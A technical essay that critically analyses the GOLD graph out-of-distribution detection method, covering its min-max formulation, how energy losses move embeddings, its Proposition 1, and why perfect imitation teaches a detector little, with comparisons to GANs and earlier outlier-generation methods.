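Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, note that a GAN's discriminator is constant at the solution, while an energy function trained with the entropy term equals −log p up to a constant, and so still measures how typical an input is. An energy model doesn't need a second player, though. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) trains one using samples that Markov chains draw from the model itself, and the model generates 256 × 256 ImageNet images that are competitive with those of strong generative models.

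### GOLD's formula and its algorithm

To play a min-max game on GOLD's formula, the generator would have to lower every term that depends on its weights, and the classifier and detector would have to raise every term that depends on theirs. L_Gen depends on both the generator and the encoder, which produces the embeddings that the generator imitates. L_Div depends on the classifier, the detector and the generator, whose samples it scores. The algorithm doesn't use L_Gen to update the encoder or L_Div to update the generator.

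| Part of GOLD | Terms that depend on its weights | Terms the algorithm trains it on |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | L_Gen, L_Div | L_Gen |
| Encoder | L_Gen, L_CLS, L_Div | L_CLS, L_Div |
| Last layer | L_CLS, L_Div | L_CLS, L_Div |
| Detector | L_Div | L_Div |

Only the last layer and the detector train as the min-max formula prescribes. The stored pseudo-outliers carry no gradient from the energy losses back to the generator. The encoder is frozen whenever L_Gen is in use, so it isn't trained to make its embeddings hard to imitate. Both missing terms depend on the weights they would train, so the actual training isn't strategically equivalent to the formula.

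The missing terms would change the method a good deal. Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding z is a single number, its energy is −z, and the real embedding is 3. Let L_Gen be the squared distance between the generated and real embeddings, and let L_Div be the generated energy minus the real energy. In GOLD's algorithm, the generator minimises (z − 3)², which puts the generated embedding at 3. Under the formula, it would minimise (z − 3)² + (3 − z), which puts the embedding at 3.5. That embedding has a lower energy than the real one, so the generator would overshoot the familiar data instead of imitating them.

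The encoder's missing term looks worse, and Wang and colleagues had good reason not to train the encoder with it. The term would reward embeddings on which the generator predicts noise poorly. For a fixed generator, that error can grow without limit as the embeddings move away from the ones it has learned, so the encoder could raise the formula's value just by making its embeddings unusual.

Training has two separate objectives. The generator minimises its imitation loss on the encoder's current embeddings, while the classifier and detector maximise L_CLS + L_Div on the generator's latest samples. Each side's update changes the problem the other is solving. This is a general-sum game, since each side's objective depends on the other's weights, but so is training any pair of networks that learn from each other's outputs, including pairs that cooperate.

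Xie, Zheng and Li (2020), in *Learning Energy-Based Model with Variational Auto-Encoder as Amortized Sampler*, built a similar pair. Their autoencoder proposes samples, a short Markov chain moves them towards low energy, the energy model trains on the results, and the autoencoder then learns to imitate them. They describe the autoencoder as chasing the energy model towards the data. The energy function shapes what the autoencoder imitates because the chain follows it, whereas GOLD's energy losses affect its generator indirectly, through the changes they have made to the encoder.

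The best argument for calling GOLD a min-max game is that imitating real embeddings makes the detector's task harder. For a frozen encoder, L_Gen is lowest when the generated embeddings have the same distribution as the real ones, which is also the optimum for a GAN's generator against a perfect discriminator. GOLD's two-class loss L_Unc is also exactly the GAN value function, with the detector's "familiar" probability p₀ in place of D. GOLD therefore contains the discriminator's half of a GAN, and would contain the generator's half too if its generator minimised L_Unc.

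But the two kinds of training differ even though they share an optimum, because a real generator never reaches it. A GAN's generator corrects the differences that the discriminator has found, whereas GOLD's generator uses its limited capacity to predict noise for all embeddings, whether or not its remaining errors affect the energy. On the other hand, the imitation loss stops GOLD's generator from producing embeddings that match the energies of real ones but otherwise look nothing like them. A generator trained only to fool the detector could do this, because the detector uses only the energy.

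Within a single detector step, GOLD is closer to noise-contrastive estimation than to a GAN. Noise-contrastive estimation is an older method that fits a density model by training a classifier to separate real data from samples of a fixed noise source. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* shows that it has the same value function as a GAN whose generator never changes. Dai and Du add that the noise should be close to the data, because a classifier that separates them easily learns little about the data. GOLD's generator step fits the noise source to the current embeddings for the same reason. An important difference is that GOLD's detector step trains the encoder and so moves the real embeddings, whereas the real data in noise-contrastive estimation stay fixed.

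### What "implicit" means

Wang and colleagues call their method adversarial because its two steps have opposed purposes, and they distinguish it from earlier methods that generate outliers with a GAN. "Implicit" means that the embeddings separate indirectly, through the energy losses.

The adversarial label fairly describes the alternation, because each step undoes part of what the other has done. That doesn't support the min-max formula, which explicitly specifies a shared objective. The experiments also use "adversarial" in the looser sense. The variant labeled as having no adversarial training fits the generator once, before the main training, and never refits it. No variant passes the detector's gradient back to the generator, so the experiments show the value of refitting but not whether the printed objective would do better or worse.

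The word "implicit" has other meanings in related work. In work on GANs, an implicit generator can produce samples but has no formula for their density. *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* (Zhao, Cao and Lin, 2021) uses the term for a generator with no weights of its own. The method turns a trained classifier into a distribution that favours inputs on which the classifier is confident, draws samples from that distribution, and then trains the classifier to be uncertain about them. Sampling favours low uncertainty and training raises it, so the two steps push the same quantity in opposite directions. In that respect, the method is closer to a min-max game than GOLD is.

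### Adversarial training on perturbed inputs

"Adversarial training" usually means a defence against small deliberate changes to an input that make a classifier wrong. Its inner step searches, within a small limit, for the change that most raises the classification loss, and its outer step trains the classifier to give the changed input its original label. This is a min-max problem, but it needs no generator, and the search starts again for every input. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) combines adversarial training with an energy model, so that the inner step moves the perturbed input towards high energy and the outer step lowers its energy again. GOLD's training instead raises the energy of inputs that resemble the familiar data, so that the detector will reject them.

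## How widening the energy gap moves the embeddings

The energy losses in GOLD's detector step depend on each node only through its energy, a single number, but they change the node's 64-dimensional embedding. The gradient of the energy with respect to the embedding determines which way the embedding moves.

### The direction of the push

Take an ordinary classifier first, without links between inputs. Its logits are fₖ = wₖ·z + bₖ, where wₖ is the weight vector of class k, and its energy is e = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ). Raising one logit changes only one term of the sum, so

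∂e/∂fₖ = −exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) = −pₖ

where pₖ is the softmax probability of class k. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) calls this identity classical and points out that standard training objectives contain it unmodified. By the chain rule,

∇e(z) = −Σₖ pₖ wₖ

A step that lowers the energy therefore moves the embedding along the average of the class weight vectors, weighted by the classifier's current probabilities.

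Suppose there are two classes with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), and no constant terms. The embedding (2, 1) has logits 2 and 1, probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, and energy −2.31. Lowering the energy pushes it along (0.73, 0.27), and adding that vector gives (2.73, 1.27), where the energy is −2.94. An embedding at (1, 1), halfway between the classes, moves by (0.5, 0.5). Its energy falls from −1.69 to −2.19, but both classes still have probability 0.5.

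The classification loss pushes in a different direction, along w_y − Σₖ pₖ wₖ, where y is the correct class. At (2, 1), with class 1 correct, this push is (0.27, −0.27), which separates the classes. Adding the two pushes gives (1, 0), which is w₁. The sum is always the correct class's weight vector, because −log p_y equals −f_y − e, and adding e leaves −f_y. Training on both losses with equal weight therefore only raises the correct logit.

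The movement depends on the weight vectors. If w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (−1, 0), the average is zero everywhere on the vertical axis, which is the boundary between the classes. The energy there is −0.69, its highest possible value. Lowering the energy pushes embeddings away from the boundary on whichever side they are, and the vertical coordinate has no effect. No pseudo-outlier could reach an energy of 2, one of the margins Wang and colleagues tried for Twitch, until training lowered the constants or turned the weight vectors.

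With a linear last layer, the energy is a concave function of the embedding. The embeddings above any energy threshold therefore form a convex region, and the accepted embeddings lie around it and extend to infinity. Such a layer can't enclose a cluster of familiar embeddings in a bounded region of low energy. In *Decoupled Graph Energy-Based Model for Node Out-of-Distribution Detection on Heterophilic Graphs*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue a related point, that classification does not train the logits to model where the data lie. On a two-dimensional set of eight Gaussian clusters, the resulting energy failed to capture the distribution. They instead compute the energy from the embedding with a separate small network, which can form bounded regions of low energy.

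The push usually makes embeddings longer as well. When the logits have no constant terms, its component along z has the same sign as the probability-weighted average of the logits, which is 1.73 at (2, 1). Lengthening the embedding without changing its direction then lowers the energy. For example, (4, 2) points the same way as (2, 1) but has a lower energy, −4.13. *Geometric Logit Decoupling for Energy-Based Graph Out-of-distribution Detection*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), identifies this coupling of length and direction as the reason energy detectors on graphs systematically misjudge outliers with long embeddings. Training that lengthens the familiar embeddings teaches the classifier to treat length as a sign of familiarity, but an outlier's embedding may be long too.

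### The familiar embeddings move and the imitations stay

In Liu and colleagues' version of outlier exposure, the outliers are real inputs that pass through the whole network, so training moves both the familiar and the outlier embeddings. GOLD's pseudo-outliers bypass the encoder, so during a detector step they stay where the generator placed them and only the familiar embeddings move.

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that training transforms the synthetic embeddings into pseudo-outliers, but they later write that the encoder and detector pull the familiar embeddings away. The later description is the accurate one. The synthetic embeddings become outliers only because the familiar embeddings have moved away from them.

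Both the familiar embeddings and the pseudo-outliers change the weights of the last layer. The gradient of the energy with respect to wₖ is −pₖz, so lowering the energy of a familiar embedding z adds a multiple of pₖz to wₖ, and raising the energy of a pseudo-outlier z̃ subtracts a multiple of pₖz̃. Over many nodes, the weight vectors turn towards the features that distinguish familiar embeddings from pseudo-outliers. The next update then moves the familiar embeddings along these new weight vectors.

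Under the margin loss, the pseudo-outliers influence the encoder only in this way. The loss term for familiar nodes, [max(0, e_ID − t_ID)]², doesn't depend on them. So a familiar node with energy −2 and a margin of −4 gets a push of four times Σₖ pₖwₖ regardless of how good the pseudo-outliers are, or whether there are any.

The two-class loss connects them more closely. For a familiar node, the slope of log p₀ with respect to its energy is p₁ · (m₀′ − m₁′), where m₀′ and m₁′ are the slopes of the detector's two outputs. The push on the energy therefore disappears if the detector's outputs don't depend on the energy, and it fades as p₁, the probability the detector gives to the node being an outlier, approaches zero. The direction of the push also depends on the detector. If the detector has learned to associate high energy with familiar nodes, this loss raises their energy, because any consistent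 difference between the groups can reduce the loss.

Chen and colleagues apply a stop-gradient, which treats the embeddings as constants, so the energy loss trains only the network that computes the energy and not the encoder. The encoder learns from the class labels and from a contrastive loss that compares each node with a summary of the whole graph. Without any outliers in training, the method improved AUROC over earlier methods by an average of 6.71% on graphs where linked nodes tend to be alike, and by 20.29% where they tend to differ. Good energy detection on graphs evidently doesn't require an energy loss that reshapes the embeddings. But the method changes several other things, so we can't tell from the comparison whether blocking the gradient helped.

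Real outliers pass through the same encoder as the familiar data, so their embeddings also move when its weights change. Suppose the encoder multiplies its input x by a single weight a, the energy is −a·x, and the familiar input is 1. Training raises a from 1 to 3. The familiar energy drops from −1 to −3, while the stored imitation remains at −1. An outlier with x = 0.2 drops only from −0.2 to −0.6, so its gap to the familiar input widens from 0.8 to 2.4. An outlier with x = 2 drops from −2 to −6. It already looked more familiar than the familiar input, and training increases that margin from 1 to 3. The gap between the familiar input and the imitation is 2 in both cases, so it can't show which kind of outlier the detector will meet.

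Wang and colleagues' plots of the Twitch run show a similar discrepancy. After the first detector step, the energies of the imitations had separated from those of the familiar nodes, but the energies of the real outliers did so only in later rounds.

### Links spread the push

In a graph convolutional network, the last layer mixes neighbouring embeddings before it applies the class weights. Node i's logits use the sum of aᵢⱼzⱼ over the node and its neighbours, where zⱼ is node j's embedding, aᵢⱼ = 1/√(nᵢnⱼ), and n is a node's number of links plus one. In a chain A–B–C, n is 2, 3 and 2, so A's logits use 0.50 of A's embedding and 0.41 of B's. Lowering A's energy therefore pushes both embeddings. It pushes B's along the average of the class weights, weighted by A's class probabilities, even if B belongs to a different class.

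Averaging the energies over neighbours spreads the push further. With GOLD's settings, A's energy after two rounds is 0.375 times its own original value plus 0.5 times B's and 0.125 times C's. A loss on A therefore pushes B's original energy harder than A's own. If all three nodes have the same loss slope, the pushes on their original energies add up to 0.75 for A, 1.5 for B and 0.75 for C, so well-connected nodes are pushed hardest, regardless of how familiar they are.

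This is harmless as long as neighbours come from the same distribution. Sun, Ma and colleagues warn in *Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection* that averaging scores may fail when links between familiar nodes and outliers dominate. Those links would also spread the effects of training to the wrong nodes. For the version of Cora with some classes left out, Wang and colleagues list 10,556 links each for the familiar part, the outlier part and the complete network, so the familiar nodes appear to keep their links to the left-out classes. If training uses those links, every step that lowers a familiar node's energy also lowers the energy of any outliers next to it.

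### How large the gap becomes

A one-dimensional example shows how the gap depends on distance. Let the imitations be draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the familiar embeddings, which started in the same place, now have mean d and variance 1. The best two-class detector has a logit equal to the log of the ratio of the two densities, as in a GAN. Here that is

log(p/q) = z²/2 − (z − d)²/2 = d·z − d²/2

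The log density ratio between familiar embeddings and imitations averages d²/2 over the familiar embeddings and −d²/2 over the imitations, so the gap is d². For any two distributions, this gap is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions.

| Distance d | Gap in log-ratio | AUROC | FPR95 | Push on a familiar embedding at d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 95% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 76% | 74% | 0.38 |
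| 2 | 4 | 92% | 36% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 9 | 98% | 9% | 0.03 |

The AUROC and FPR95 treat the imitations as the outliers. The last column is the slope of log p₀ with respect to the embedding, d / (1 + exp(d²/2)). The slope is zero when the two distributions coincide, peaks at a distance of about 1.2, and has almost vanished by 3, even though the energy gap grows faster there. The two-class loss therefore has little effect on nodes it already classifies well. The margin loss keeps pushing until the energies reach their margins, wherever the imitations are.

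Refitting the generator removes the whole gap at once. A generator that learns the new familiar distribution produces draws with mean d, so the density ratio becomes 1 everywhere and the best detector can only guess, although no familiar embedding has moved. If the next detector step shifts the familiar embeddings by another 2 units, the gap is again 4, not the 16 that a total distance of 4 would give. The gap in any round measures the distance from the latest imitations, so it can stay the same from round to round while the familiar embeddings move further from where they started.

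### What Proposition 1 proves

Wang and colleagues give one theoretical result about these losses, Proposition 1, which states that training on the two-class loss and the divergence regulariser will overall lower the transformed energy e′ of familiar nodes and raise that of pseudo-outliers. The proof treats the original energies e as fixed and differentiates only with respect to the detector's weights.

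This analysis sets both loss weights to 1 and replaces the squared terms of the divergence regulariser with unsquared ones. Because e′ = −log(exp m₀ + exp m₁), the two-class term for a familiar node, log p₀, equals m₀ + e′. Adding the regulariser's e − e′ gives m₀ + e, so training raises the "familiar" output m₀, which lowers e′. For a pseudo-outlier, the sum is m₁ + 2e′ − e, and its gradient is −2p₀ with respect to m₀ and 1 − 2p₁ with respect to m₁. If p₁ is above 0.5, training lowers both outputs and e′ rises.

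The proof therefore assumes that the detector already gives pseudo-outliers more than a 50% chance of being outliers. This assumption is unnecessary, which matters because a freshly refitted generator should leave the detector close to guessing, where the assumption may fail. If training could adjust the two outputs directly, the combined push on e′ would be 2 − 5p₁ + 4p₁², which is positive for every value of p₁.

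Dropping the square matters more. Wang and colleagues justify it by noting that the same weights optimise a positive quantity and its square. That is true for one node, but the detector shares its weights among all nodes, and squaring changes how much each node counts. The squared loss is thirty times as steep at a node where e and e′ differ by 3 as at one where they differ by 0.1, while the unsquared loss has the same slope at both.

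With the square, the proposition can fail even for a single pseudo-outlier. The regulariser's slope is then 2(e′ − e), which shrinks to zero as e′ approaches e. When the detector is already right, the two-class loss pushes e′ the other way, because it raises m₁ and so lowers e′. The regulariser is sure to outweigh this only if e′ exceeds e by about 0.1 or more, and it has no effect when e′ is below e. For example, a pseudo-outlier with e = −1 and outputs (0, 1) has e′ = −1.31, and the detector gives it a 73% chance of being an outlier. One unit step on the two-class loss changes the outputs to (−0.27, 1.27), which improves the classification but moves e′ towards the familiar end, to −1.46.

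The proof also considers familiar nodes and pseudo-outliers separately. But two nodes with the same energy always have the same e′, so training the detector can't lower one and raise the other. Wang and colleagues' plots show the two groups' energies overlapping at the start of each detector step, after the generator has caught up. Separating them requires the classifier to change. The proposition doesn't cover the classifier, the encoder, the generator or the convergence of the alternation, so it can't explain why the embeddings separate.

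### A rescaled energy ranks nodes the same way

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if the detector turns e into e′ by any strictly increasing function. FPR95 also stays the same, because the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar nodes changes along with the scores. A strictly decreasing function reverses the order. A wider gap in e′ than in e, as in the plots Wang and colleagues present for Twitch and Cora, is therefore not by itself evidence of better detection.

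The detector can still improve AUROC through the gradients it sends to the classifier during training, through a non-monotone function, or through its place in the order of operations.

The gradients are the most plausible cause of the embeddings' movement. They change the last layer and the encoder, which changes the order of the original energies. After this training, the detector might not be needed at test time.

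A function that rises in some places and falls in others can reorder nodes, for better or worse. For example, it could rank an outlier at −5 above a familiar node at −4, which no increasing function can do.

GOLD's formula can easily reorder nodes in a harmful way, because e′ is low whenever either output is high. In a good two-class detector, m₀ decreases and m₁ increases as the energy rises, for example m₀ = −(e + 3) and m₁ = e + 3. Then e′ is about −3.0 at both e = −6 and e = 0, but −0.69 at e = −3. The transformed energy is highest for nodes near the boundary, so if the outliers lie further from the boundary than the familiar nodes do, they get lower transformed energies and the ranking is reversed.

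That would explain the strangely low AUROC of 10.2% on Twitch when the two-class loss was the only energy loss. A detector that had learned the classes well could produce this result, but so could a classifier whose original energies were in the wrong order. The divergence regulariser is meant to prevent the first problem by making both outputs low for pseudo-outliers.

The order of operations matters because averaging lets one extremely low energy pull a neighbouring outlier's energy far down, the problem raised in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*. If an increasing function had first kept every energy above −10, an outlier at −2 could fall no lower than −6 after one round of averaging and would still rank above an ordinary node at −7. So even a monotone detector could change the AUROC if it were applied before the averaging. In GOLD as published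 it is applied afterwards, since Wang and colleagues state that all the energies in their framework are already averaged. The released code would have to depart from the paper, for instance by averaging e′ again, for this effect to contribute.

Wang and colleagues' test without the detector can't separate these explanations, because removing the detector also removes the two losses that need it. A test that takes less compute would be to calculate the AUROC of one fully trained model twice, from the averaged energy e and from e′. If the two values match, the function is effectively monotone and any benefit came from training.

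## Why a perfect imitation teaches the detector nothing

If GOLD's generator step succeeded completely, the synthetic embeddings would have the same distribution as the familiar ones, and the detector step would have no difference to learn. Two methods from 2017 addressed the same problem by deliberately making the generator imitate badly. GOLD instead trains the generator to imitate closely and relies on the encoder to move the familiar embeddings away from the synthetic ones.

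### The argument

1. A detector trained to separate two sets of samples can learn only how their densities differ.
2. A perfect generator makes the two densities equal.
3. So the better the generator imitates, the less its samples teach the detector about outliers.

The two-class loss clearly fits this argument, because its best detector depends only on the ratio of the two densities, as in a GAN. The bounded margin loss fits it too. Suppose the network could choose the energy e freely at every embedding. Where familiar embeddings have density p and generated ones density q, an energy between the two margins costs p(e − t_ID)² + q(t_OOD − e)², which is smallest at

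e* = (p · t_ID + q · t_OOD) / (p + q)

With margins of −4 for familiar embeddings and 2 for generated ones, the best energy is −2.5 where familiar embeddings are three times as dense as generated ones, and −1 where the densities are equal. A perfect generator makes the densities equal everywhere, so the best energy is −1 wherever familiar embeddings occur. Training on class labels doesn't prevent this, because adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the class probabilities.

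Training against a perfect imitation could make the detector worse. Ordinary training tends to give familiar inputs low energies, which is why the plain energy score works. If a detector step reached its optimum against a perfect imitation, it would raise any energies that were below −1 and erase part of that signal.

Real outliers often lie where neither set has samples. Neither loss has a term for embeddings there, so their energies depend on how the network extrapolates.

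### Imperfect generators and small samples

The argument is exact only when the imitation is perfect. Otherwise, what the detector learns depends on where the generator's errors are as well as how large they are. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, and the familiar ones form two equal clusters around −3 and 3, each with variance 1. A crude generator matches only their overall mean and variance, drawing from one bell curve with mean 0 and variance 10. The best detector then gives an embedding at 3 a 71% chance of being familiar. An embedding at 0, in the gap between the clusters, gets 3%, and one at 10 gets practically none. Training against the crude generator therefore teaches the detector where the gap is and where the data end, which it could not learn from a generator that reproduced both clusters exactly.

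Some errors are less useful. If the generator copied only the left cluster, the best detector would learn to treat embeddings on the right as familiar, and it would accept an outlier at 10 with near certainty.

The argument is also weaker for small samples, because two finite sets from the same distribution differ by chance, and a flexible network can learn those differences. Even a linear boundary in 64 dimensions has a 50% chance of perfectly separating 130 points with random labels. GOLD's smallest familiar graph has 904 nodes, so its networks could probably lower their losses somewhat against a perfect imitation. But what they learned from chance differences wouldn't carry over to new inputs.

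### An extra class for generated inputs

*Good Semi-supervised Learning that Requires a Bad GAN* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2017) gave the earliest clear statement of the problem. The paper is about semi-supervised learning, in which a classifier learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Researchers had noticed that the GANs that produced the best images were not the ones that helped the classifier most.

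The classifier has K real classes and one extra class for generated inputs. Training maximises

E_labelled[log P(y | x, real)] + E_unlabelled[log P(real | x)] + E_gen[log P(generated | x)]

The first term rewards the correct label, and the other two reward telling real inputs from generated ones. The logit of the extra class is fixed at 0, so

P(generated | x) = 1 / (1 + Σₖ exp(fₖ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−e))

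where e is the energy score computed from the K real classes. The log-odds that an input is generated are exactly its energy. The classifier is therefore an energy detector with its threshold at 0, and the results of Dai and colleagues bear directly on methods like GOLD.

The first proposition in "Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN" assumes a perfect generator and a network that can represent any function. Any classifier that fits the labelled examples as well as possible, however badly it does on new inputs, can then be adjusted by adding its energy at each input to all of its logits there. For example, logits of (5, 0, 0), with energy −5.01, become (−0.01, −5.01, −5.01), with energy 0. This leaves the class probabilities unchanged, and the classifier now gives every input a 50% chance of being generated, which is the best possible answer against a perfect generator. The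 adjusted classifier therefore maximises the whole objective while making exactly the same mistakes as the original.

The objective therefore no longer favours good classifiers over bad ones, though training may still find a good one. As Dai and colleagues point out, when several solutions are equally good under the objective, the optimisation algorithm determines which one training reaches.

The proposed remedy is a "complement" generator, which fills the space between the classes. Each class has a core, the region of embeddings where its density exceeds a threshold chosen for that class, and the cores must not touch. The generator covers everything outside the cores within a convex region that contains them all. Suppose the trained classifier gets the labelled examples right, gives every generated embedding only negative logits, and gives every unlabelled example at least one positive logit.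 By the second proposition, it then assigns the right class to every embedding in every core.

Suppose, for contradiction, that an embedding in the dog core had its largest logit for "cat". That logit would be positive, and the cat logit is also positive at some labelled cat. Logits are linear in the embedding, so the cat logit would be positive everywhere on the line segment between the two embeddings. But the segment crosses the gap between the cores, where the generated samples have pushed the cat logit to zero or below.

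The same linearity limits the scheme as an outlier detector, because the region of embeddings it rejects can't surround a class. Dai and colleagues therefore restrict the generator to a bounded region, and their guarantee doesn't cover outliers outside it.

On images they could only approximate a complement generator. Theirs had three goals:

- spread the samples out;
- avoid images that a separately trained density model rates as likely;
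- match the average embedding of real images.

With 1,000 labelled pictures of house numbers, the classifier's error was 6.83% with a generator that only matched the average and 4.25% with the best model. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, the error fell from 16.14% to 14.41%.

Spreading the samples out produced most of this gain. The density goal does the most to turn an imitation into a complement, but it reduced the house-number error only from 4.25% to 4.19%. The generated house numbers were already less likely than the threshold, leaving almost nothing to correct. On handwritten digits, the density goal cut mistakes from 85.0 to 79.5, but each figure has a standard deviation of about 10. These experiments are good evidence that a poor imitation can help a classifier, but weaker evidence that deliberately aiming for low density helps.

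*Semi-supervised Learning using Adversarial Training with Good and Bad Samples* (2019) later combined the two kinds of generator. It trains a good one, whose labelled images serve as extra training data, and a bad one, which pushes the class boundaries into the gaps between classes.

### A generator drawn to uncertain inputs

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, applied a similar idea to outlier detection. They trained a classifier with weights θ, an image generator G and a discriminator D on one objective:

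min over G, max over D, min over θ, of
E_in[−log P(y | x)] + β · E_G[KL(U ‖ P(· | x))] + E_in[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))]

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on familiar images. The last two form the GAN value function, which keeps the generated images close to the familiar ones. The β term measures how far the classifier's probabilities for a generated image are from U, the uniform distribution over the classes. With two classes, this distance is 0 when the classifier gives each class 50%, 0.51 when it gives one class 90%, and 1.61 when it gives one class 99%.

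The classifier lowers the β term by becoming less sure about the generated images, and the generator lowers it by moving to images the classifier is already unsure about, so the two cooperate on that term. Only the generator and the discriminator are opponents. Lee and colleagues claim that their alternating updates are guaranteed to converge because each update lowers the objective, but the discriminator's update raises it.

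The β term is what prevents a perfect imitation. Suppose the classifier is frozen, the discriminator always responds optimally, and the generator can produce any distribution q. Setting the slope of the generator's loss to zero gives

q / (p + q) = c · exp(−β · KL(x))

wherever the familiar density p is above zero, with c chosen so that q adds up to one. If β is 0, c is ½ and q equals p, as in an ordinary GAN. Now suppose that β is 1, that 90% of the familiar images lie where the classifier is 99% sure between two classes, and that the other 10% lie where it is undecided. The best generator then puts only 19% of its samples among the confident images and 81% among the undecided ones.

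The same calculation reveals a weakness. If the classifier is as unsure about some of the familiar images as it is about anything else, the best generator's samples all stay inside the region that the familiar images occupy, gathered at its sparse edge. Zhao and colleagues make a related objection, that samples on the border of the familiar data may not be outliers.

Lee and colleagues wanted outliers near the border because of an experiment in two dimensions. They trained a small network on two clusters plus 100 outliers. When the outliers came from a square 100 units wide, the network was still overconfident near the clusters. With the same number from a square 40 units wide, it was confident only on the clusters and unsure everywhere else in the large square. They concluded that an effect near the border might spread outwards to the whole space.

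The main tests used a 13-layer image classifier and scored each image by its highest softmax probability. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

| Outliers at test time | Ordinary training | Trained with real house numbers as outliers | Trained with the joint objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 46.6% | 99.9% | 66.8% |
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 39.6% | 31.8% | 72.0% |
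| LSUN (scenes) | 40.7% | 34.8% | 75.1% |

Training on real outliers of one kind made the classifier nearly perfect on that kind and worse on the others. The generator gave moderate gains on all three kinds without any outside images. When house numbers were the familiar data, the joint objective reached 97.6% to 99.6%.

The gains that Lee and colleagues reported are probably inflated. They chose their settings using 1,000 images from each outlier set and reported the best test result, and ordinary training did worse than guessing on all three sets. Hendrycks and colleagues later got only a small gain from this kind of generator on CIFAR-10.

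Lee and colleagues also tried an ordinary GAN, trained only to imitate the familiar images. Its samples often improved detection, though less than those of the joint objective. The researchers suggest the samples helped because an ordinary GAN imitates imperfectly and happens to produce a few on the sparse border.

### How much of the border such generators cover

Lee and colleagues had also shown, in two dimensions, that their generator's samples traced the border of the familiar data. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) noticed that the classifier in that demonstration had already trained on outliers from around the clusters. The generator only had to find where the classifier had learned to make uncertain predictions, and those outliers aren't available in a real application.

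They repeated the experiment without the head start. Even after much tuning, the generated points lay close to the familiar data but covered only part of the border, and they varied too little to improve detection. They attribute this to the objective, which rewards samples for lying where the classifier is unsure but doesn't require them to cover every such place. Lee and colleagues had tested an extra term that spreads the samples out. It raised the CIFAR-10 AUROC on all three outlier sets, by 2.7 to 6.4 points, but at the 95% threshold the classifier detected only 13.2% of the house numbers, down from 25.4%. They left the term optional.

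Uncertainty did not spread outwards as hoped either. Vernekar and colleagues trained a classifier on two clusters and on outliers placed close around them, and it was highly confident about many points further out. This agrees with the theorem of Hein and colleagues on piecewise-linear networks. A classifier with an extra "reject" class, trained on the same outliers, flagged the distant points correctly, though the group could not guarantee that this always happens.

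Lee and colleagues had also tried a reject class, with worse results. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the training outliers, the reject class had an AUROC of 5.2% on TinyImageNet, compared with 31.8% for the uniform-probability loss. They blamed overfitting to the training outliers. Vernekar and colleagues replied that the outliers may have followed the border of the familiar data badly. They were writing about generated outliers, whereas the outliers in that test were real photographs. Their explanation could still be right, because house numbers are hardly on the border of CIFAR-10.

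*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) generates outliers without a GAN. It uses a variational autoencoder to learn the surface in image space near which the familiar images lie. Some outliers are familiar images pushed off this surface at right angles, and others lie on the surface but far from the centre of their class. Any familiar image can be the starting point for an outlier, so the samples vary as much as the data do. Covering every direction off the surface would still take many samples, because a digit image has 784 pixels and the autoencoder's code has 8 numbers, which leaves 776 such directions. Vernekar and colleagues found that a few outliers per image were enough in practice.

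With pictures of clothing as familiar data and handwritten digits as outliers, this method reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 67.0% for Lee and colleagues' method and 70.6% for a plain softmax score. A distance-based detector that trains on no outliers did better still, at 99.5%. When the familiar digits were 0 to 4 and the outliers were 5 to 9, this method, Lee and colleagues' method and the plain softmax score were nearly level, at 93.8%, 92.9% and 94.2%. So covering the border helped a great deal against outliers of a different kind, but not against unseen digits. All of these tests used small greyscale images.

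Later methods mostly still aim for close but imperfect imitation, but they have dropped the joint GAN. *RODEO* (2025) starts a diffusion model from familiar images and steers it with the names of related classes. Using only the images or only the names gave worse results. *GOOD* (2025) uses a classifier to steer a pretrained diffusion model towards sparse regions, so the variety of its outliers depends on what that model has learned. For graphs, *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) first trains an autoencoder to imitate the embeddings, then moves the samples towards higher energy in small steps to avoid producing meaningless embeddings. All three build the departure from familiar data into the generation process.

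### GOLD's way out: imitate, then move the encoder

GOLD's generator has no term that pushes its samples away from the familiar data. Wang and colleagues want the samples to start as close to that data as possible, because otherwise the generator might produce distant, meaningless embeddings. Refitting the generator in every round then keeps the pseudo-outliers from ending up too far from the familiar data.

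The argument that pseudo-outliers should lie close to the data is partly right. The two-class loss has almost no effect once the two groups are well separated, so distant pseudo-outliers soon stop improving the classifier. Lee and colleagues' experiment with the two squares also supports closeness. But CIFAR-10 photographs barely helped Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier, although the two sets are very similar. Vernekar and colleagues' results suggest that close outliers also have to surround the data, and GOLD has no term that encourages this.

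GOLD can still learn when the imitation is perfect, because its encoder can move the familiar embeddings, which the perfect-imitation argument treats as fixed. Suppose a familiar node has energy −1. A pseudo-outlier with the same embedding cancels the node's margin-loss gradient in the last layer but not in the encoder, because pseudo-outliers never pass through the encoder. The encoder therefore moves the familiar embedding towards lower energy, and the imitation no longer matches it.

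The detector's losses train the encoder through the gradient of the energy, which would be zero if the energy were completely flat. But a linear last layer that distinguishes the classes can't have the same energy everywhere, so some gradient nearly always remains. Against a very good generator, the margin loss has to start moving the embeddings, because the two-class loss provides no gradient when the detector can only guess.

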